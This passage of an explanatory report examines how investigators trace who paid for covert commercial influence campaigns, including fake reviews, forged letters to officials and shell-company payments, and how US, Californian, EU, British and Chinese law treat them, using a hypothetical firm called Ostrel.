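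Civil discovery seems well suited to a company that a competitor has smeared, because the company can afford a lawyer and does not have to wait for a prosecutor. However, both sides may prefer to settle first, as Meowant and PetPivot did.

Undercover reporting requires deceiving people. Forbidden Stories judged that the deception was in the public interest and that no other method would have worked. Undercover reporting is probably more useful against an operator that sells to strangers than against one that works for a few companies it already knows.

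### When the payments lead to a shell company

Financial records can also fail to identify the person an investigator is looking for. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, which support candidates who oppose strict regulation of AI. Think Big, which backs Democrats, had paid 96.8% of its $6.7 million in spending to a company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission, which backs Republicans, had paid 94.4% of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group.

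Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. No other federal political committee had reported paying Summit Ridge. The complaint alleges that the two companies are shells that hide who really received more than $10.5 million.

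The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they have complied with campaign finance law (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). A new company with one customer can be legitimate, and a general contractor also receives most of a project's money before paying others to do the work. The shared registration date and the mail-centre addresses are weak evidence on their own. It is harder to explain how a company with no visible staff or history could provide such a wide range of services itself, but even if it used suppliers, the super PACs may not have had to name them. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a later finding by The Intercept that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. The network did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

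In this case the public knows who provided the money but not who the suppliers were. The super PACs got nearly all of their money from a parent group, Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Birnbaum reports that Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, has faced criticism for disclosing little about some of its donors. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with that network, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

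A company could use the same arrangement to hide that it paid for a covert campaign. If Ostrel paid a new consultancy in Delaware, which then paid the public affairs firm, Ostrel's accounts would show only a consultant's fee, and the firm's would show a payment from an unfamiliar company. An investigator who subpoenaed either of them would still need the consultancy's bank records to connect the two. The Campaign Legal Center noticed the pattern because super PACs have to report whom they pay, but Ostrel would not have to publish a list of its suppliers.

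### How confident should an investigator be?

Only ten of the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed gave a confidence level for an attribution. Eight gave high and two gave medium. Microsoft takes its three levels from American intelligence agencies. Low confidence means the information is questionable or too fragmentary, moderate means it is credible but lacks corroboration, and high means it is good enough for a solid judgment, though that judgment could still be wrong.

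The table adapts those levels to the question of who paid for a commercial campaign. An investigator should rate the operator separately.

| Confidence in the client | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company would benefit, and nothing else connects it to the campaign | The laboratory that Team Jorge's profiles defended |
| Low | The company would benefit and has a general connection to the operator or its backers | Sempra, a client of the lobbying firm where the organiser of the South Coast emails is a partner |
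| Moderate | At least two independent links between the company and the operator, one of them specific to the campaign | Inclusive Conservation Group and Rally Forge |
| High | A record of payment or instructions for this campaign, or the client's own admission, with support from a second source | Entergy's crowds in New Orleans and Samsung's posts in Taiwan |

Confidence in the attribution of the Inclusive Conservation Group campaign would rise to high if someone authenticated the grant application or found an invoice. Facebook may have had such evidence, but readers can't count documents it did not publish. Several news stories that repeat one anonymous claim count as a single source, and so do a platform's announcement and a research report that relies on it. Stanford's domain records were additional evidence because Facebook's announcement did not include them.

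A company's denial should lower confidence that it paid for a campaign only if the denial includes something an investigator can check, since guilty and innocent companies would both deny it. A claim that a campaign had no client also needs financial evidence, because a careful client would leave no public links either.

Investigators can be highly confident that a company paid for a campaign without being able to show that it knew about the deception. New York's investigators could not prove that the broadband companies knew. If an investigator found the firm's invoice to Ostrel and a matching bank transfer, but no emails about fake signatures, a fair report would say that Ostrel paid for the campaign and that its knowledge of the forgeries was unproven.

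## What does the law forbid, and who enforces it?

No law in the United States bans commercial influence operations as such. Anyone who wants to punish one has to show that the operator broke some other law in running it, and which law applies depends on whom the campaign deceived. Suppose Ostrel's contractor signs strangers' names to letters about the efficiency standard, posts fake reviews of Kelvane's heat pumps and conceals who is paying. A prosecutor may be able to bring a case over the letters, and a consumer regulator or Kelvane may be able to bring one over the reviews, but concealing who is paying may not break any law.

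### Signing other people's names

Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A contractor that forges comments on a federal rule could be guilty of it. A client that never asked where the signatures came from would be much harder to convict, and New York's net neutrality settlements were also only with the contractors.

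California's Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974, has a more specific ban. It forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or sending officials messages under invented or stolen names. But according to the Assembly Committee on Elections, companies that employed lobbyists could do these things themselves as long as no lobbyist or lobbying firm was directly involved.

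AB 1736, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 July 2026, extends the ban to those companies from January 2027. Nobody in either house voted against it, according to *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), a memo for the state's Fair Political Practices Commission. The commission sponsored the bill and enforces the act, and violations are also misdemeanours.

The Assembly committee found only one enforcement action under the ban in half a century of the commission's records. In that case, in 2012, a lobbying firm and a lobbyist paid $2,000 in penalties for a message sent to the legislature on behalf of a coalition that did not exist.

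Gail Pellerin, AB 1736's author, defended the bill by saying that bots had sent the Federal Communications Commission more than 22 million comments in 2017, written too well for anyone to flag them immediately as AI. The 22 million figure included genuine comments, and most of the fakes were crude copies. These errors do not affect the bill's ban, which applies whether or not anyone used AI.

The act covers state legislation and state regulations, but not the lobbying of cities, counties and other local agencies, which seem to include regional air districts. The ban also doesn't apply to a client that employs no lobbyist in California, or to a software vendor or list broker that is not a lobbying firm.

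SB 1159, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, also covers local bodies. Most of it states that an AI system is not a "person" who can request records, comment on rules or speak at meetings under seven California laws. No agency had treated AI systems as people, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

A provision the committee added in June is likely to matter more, because it forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to make it look as if a person had contacted a government agency when nobody had. People may still use AI for their own letters, provided they don't write far more often than a person ordinarily would. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says public comments at local meetings "must come from real people, not AI bots", but the law does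 not require agencies to check.

The two California laws overlap only partly. The table applies to a hypothetical company that has a lobbyist and has ordered letters in the names of people who never agreed to them.

| Recipient | Letters written with AI | Letters from a template |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | AB 1736 and SB 1159 | AB 1736 |
| Local board | SB 1159 | Neither, though general fraud laws may apply |

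The organisers of the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns say they used no AI. If that is true, neither law would cover forged letters like the ones those boards received. The letter Rachel Antell was offered, which included an invented memory of hardship, would probably also be legal under SB 1159, because a real person would have read it and sent it.

SB 1159 sets no penalty for breaking its new ban and names nobody to enforce it. Prosecutors might be able to use the state's unfair competition law, though no court has yet tested this. That law lets them seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act, which could add up to a large sum for thousands of forged letters.

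### Fake reviews

American law is much stricter about deceiving shoppers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles consumer protection and competition, and its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. The rule bans buying and selling fake reviews, paying for positive or negative reviews, and buying fake signs of social media influence. Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews* explains that a company may not make a reward depend on the opinion in the review, so Ostrel can't pay customers for one-star reviews of Kelvane's heat pumps. The ban on fake reviews applies whether a person or a language model writes them.

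The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. If a court counted each fake review as a separate violation, a solar installer who wrote thirty could owe about $1.6 million.

The FTC first sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. It then brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on the company's website. Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not* adds that TruHeight had allegedly bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, run by bots that posted software-generated comments on the company's own pages. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the company and its principals have to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest, according to the FTC.

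In May 2026 the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that had allegedly listed thousands of nonexistent local repair firms. The FTC says the company posted fake five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews from angry customers. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) notes that Minnesota filed a similar suit at the same time. Newsroom America reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November to pay $100 million over several complaints, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews.

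All these companies were allegedly improving their own reputations. The law also lets the FTC punish paid attacks on a competitor, but the FTC did not use that power in any of these cases.

Other countries have similar bans. Since April 2025 British law has forbidden businesses to submit or commission fake reviews, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first. The European Union has forbidden businesses since 2022 to submit or commission false consumer reviews to promote products, and national authorities enforce the ban. Both laws cover commissioning, so a client can't escape them just by hiring an agency. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses to mislead buyers with fake reviews or to help others do so.

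### Is the toolmaker responsible?

An American regulator and a Chinese court have reached opposite conclusions about companies that sell AI writing tools. The FTC sued one such company, Rytr, in September 2024, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The settlement barred Rytr from offering a service that generates reviews.

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order on the same day it announced its ten warning letters. The FTC's *Rytr Order* concluded that the service had not broken the law and that the ban burdened innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quoted an official as saying the agency should not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The FTC said it would still pursue people who used AI to deceive consumers.

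A Hangzhou court found two toolmakers liable for unfair competition. Their software wrote fake product recommendations to be posted on a social media platform, which misled consumers and damaged the platform. The OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* says in its headline that the companies were "fined", but its summary describes an order to stop the service and pay RMB 100,000 (about $14,000) in damages.

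The difference may come partly from the products themselves. Rytr sold a range of writing tools with many honest uses, while the Hangzhou tools apparently produced posts for one platform whose users expected real recommendations. The Hangzhou approach makes more sense for a product designed to invent customers. It would be a poor rule for general chatbots, because their makers can't tell from a request for a cheerful review whether the user has tried the item being reviewed.

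### Attacking a rival

A company that a competitor has smeared does not have to wait for a regulator. The Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, also lets businesses sue over false advertising, including false claims about another company's products. To win damages, Kelvane would generally have to prove that:

- Ostrel made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising or promotion;
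- the statement deceived a substantial number of buyers, or was likely to;
- it was likely to influence what they bought;
- it entered interstate commerce; and
- Kelvane lost sales or goodwill as a result.

A laboratory can test a claim by fake homeowners that Kelvane's heat pumps stop working below freezing, and buyers will obviously care about it. A post saying "I hate my heat pump" would be harder to sue over because it is an opinion, even though the homeowner does not exist. Kelvane would also have to show that the posts were advertising, which is easier if they recommend an Ostrel heater than if they only complain. Letters to an agency about a rule would almost certainly not count as advertising.

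A successful plaintiff can get compensation, a court order to stop the claims, and sometimes the defendant's profits. In 2014 the Supreme Court limited this law to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their sales or reputation, so shoppers can't sue under it. Kelvane could add a defamation claim under state law, as Wolf River did against Google, but that also requires a false statement of fact. The target of a damaging but true story usually has no remedy, even if a competitor secretly paid to spread it.

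EU and British rules allow companies to compare themselves with competitors in advertisements but not to discredit or denigrate them. China's law, as revised in 2025, forbids businesses from fabricating or spreading false information that harms another company's reputation, or directing anyone else to do so, which covers a client that hires an agency. But a court still needs evidence of who gave the instructions, and nobody has produced any in the attacks on Chinese carmakers.

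### Do AI labelling laws cover these texts?

California's bot law makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An automated account that posed as a homeowner and recommended Ostrel's heaters would break the law. An automated account that urged people to write to an air board probably would not, because the board's vote is not an election. The law applies only to accounts that are almost entirely automated, so an operator whose staff approved each post could argue that its accounts were not bots.

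Two relevant duties under the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the text those systems generate so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, but proposed no delay for publishers.

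A private letter to an official is not published, and a review of a water heater is unlikely to count as information on a matter of public interest. LKM's articles about Congo are more likely to meet that description, though the agency could avoid labelling them by having an editor approve them and accepting responsibility for them. The text might still contain the provider's hidden mark if nobody had rewritten it.

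China has the most extensive rules. Since September 2025, they have required AI services to label the text they generate, users to declare AI content when they post it, and platforms to look for undeclared AI content. The rules cover the AI-written articles about carmakers, but an operator who buys accounts in strangers' names is unlikely to declare them.

| Law | What must be disclosed | Does it cover a letter to an official? |
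|---|---|---|
| California bot law | That an account is a bot, in sales and elections | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Machine-readable marks on AI text; a notice on some published text | Only the marks |
| Chinese labelling rules | AI content, including text | The AI service's label, but not the duty to declare posts |
| California AI Transparency Act | Marks on AI audio, images and video | No |

Newsom also signed a bill that extends the California AI Transparency Act to smaller AI systems by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) does not mention any extension of the Act to text.

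### Hiding the client

Companies that pay influencers to promote their products generally have to make sure the influencers disclose the payment. Messages to officials rarely come with a similar duty. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers people who are paid to contact officials themselves, but not those who are paid to get the public to do it. The act also exempts comments sent in response to a notice in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their proposed rules. In 2007 the Senate removed a provision from an ethics bill that would have made firms report large paid grassroots campaigns.

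If Ostrel paid Hot Water for All to collect letters from people who had read and agreed with them, it would therefore probably break no federal disclosure law. Whether Kelvane could instead sue Ostrel for trying to suppress competition is very similar to a question the Supreme Court answered in 1961.

After the Second World War, trucks were taking freight from the railroads. A group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to turn the public against long-distance truckers and encourage laws that would hurt them. The firm's material often appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups, although the railroads had paid for it. In Pennsylvania, the railroads persuaded the governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

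Forty-one Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They won at trial, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the act regulates business rather than politics, and that if a law restrains trade, the restraint comes from the government that passed it. Officials need to hear what people want, and people often want laws that benefit them at others' expense. Reading the act to punish them for asking would raise serious questions about the constitutional right to petition.

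Black did not defend the railroads' methods, but he wrote that their deception "can be of no consequence so far as the Sherman Act is concerned". The truckers had also lost their customers' goodwill, which the court treated as a side effect of a genuine attempt to influence the law. In 1965, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the court applied the same reasoning to lobbying of executive officials. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects most attempts to influence government from antitrust claims, even those meant to eliminate a competitor.

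The protection does not cover a "sham", in which a company uses a government process itself to hurt a rival and does not care about the result. Ostrel would be safe if it wanted the agency to drop the standard. It would be more exposed if it flooded the docket only to delay the agency's decision, but its motive would be hard to prove. Courts also tolerate fewer falsehoods when an agency is deciding a particular case, as a court would, than when it is making general policy.

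The doctrine also doesn't protect lobbying aimed at private organisations. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. They paid for 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not protected petitioning, although many governments later adopted the code as law.

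The Noerr-Pennington doctrine mainly blocks antitrust suits, so a prosecutor can still charge someone with forgery for signing strangers' names to letters. But if Kelvane brought an antitrust suit over letters that were secretly funded and willingly signed, it would probably lose.

### The case for anonymous and assisted advocacy

People may have good reasons to conceal their role in a campaign. In 1995 the Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court held that the Constitution protects anonymous political leaflets, partly because their authors may fear retaliation. An Ostrel engineer who secretly supports the efficiency standard has the same concern.

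Help with writing deserves protection for similar reasons. Companies can hire writers, and a language model gives a disabled resident or someone with little English a cheap alternative. The First Amendment Coalition, a group that defends free speech and open government, told the Assembly privacy committee that an agency could ignore people by declaring them to be AI. The committee responded by protecting people's use of AI for their own messages. But the condition on volume could still apply to researchers who send the same records request to hundreds of agencies.

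These arguments are much stronger for the people who sign letters than for a company that pays for ten thousand of them. Officials can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but to judge how widely the public shares it, they need to know that one company organised the letters. If Ostrel disclosed its role, it would lose little except the false impression of wide public support that it had paid for. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for lobbyists partly because special interests might otherwise succeed while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal".

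Disclosure can still harm some sponsors. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members had faced threats and lost their jobs. A disclosure rule for paid campaigns could avoid much of this danger if it applied only above a certain level of spending and required campaigns to name their main funders, not their signatories.

California's new laws do not go that far. They may help to punish a client that an investigator has already found, but they would not require Hot Water for All to tell an official who funds it. Ostrel might be at risk if the group existed only as a website, like the imaginary coalition in the 2012 case. Ostrel could reduce that risk by incorporating the group and recruiting a few real members, and it still would not have to put its own name on the letters.
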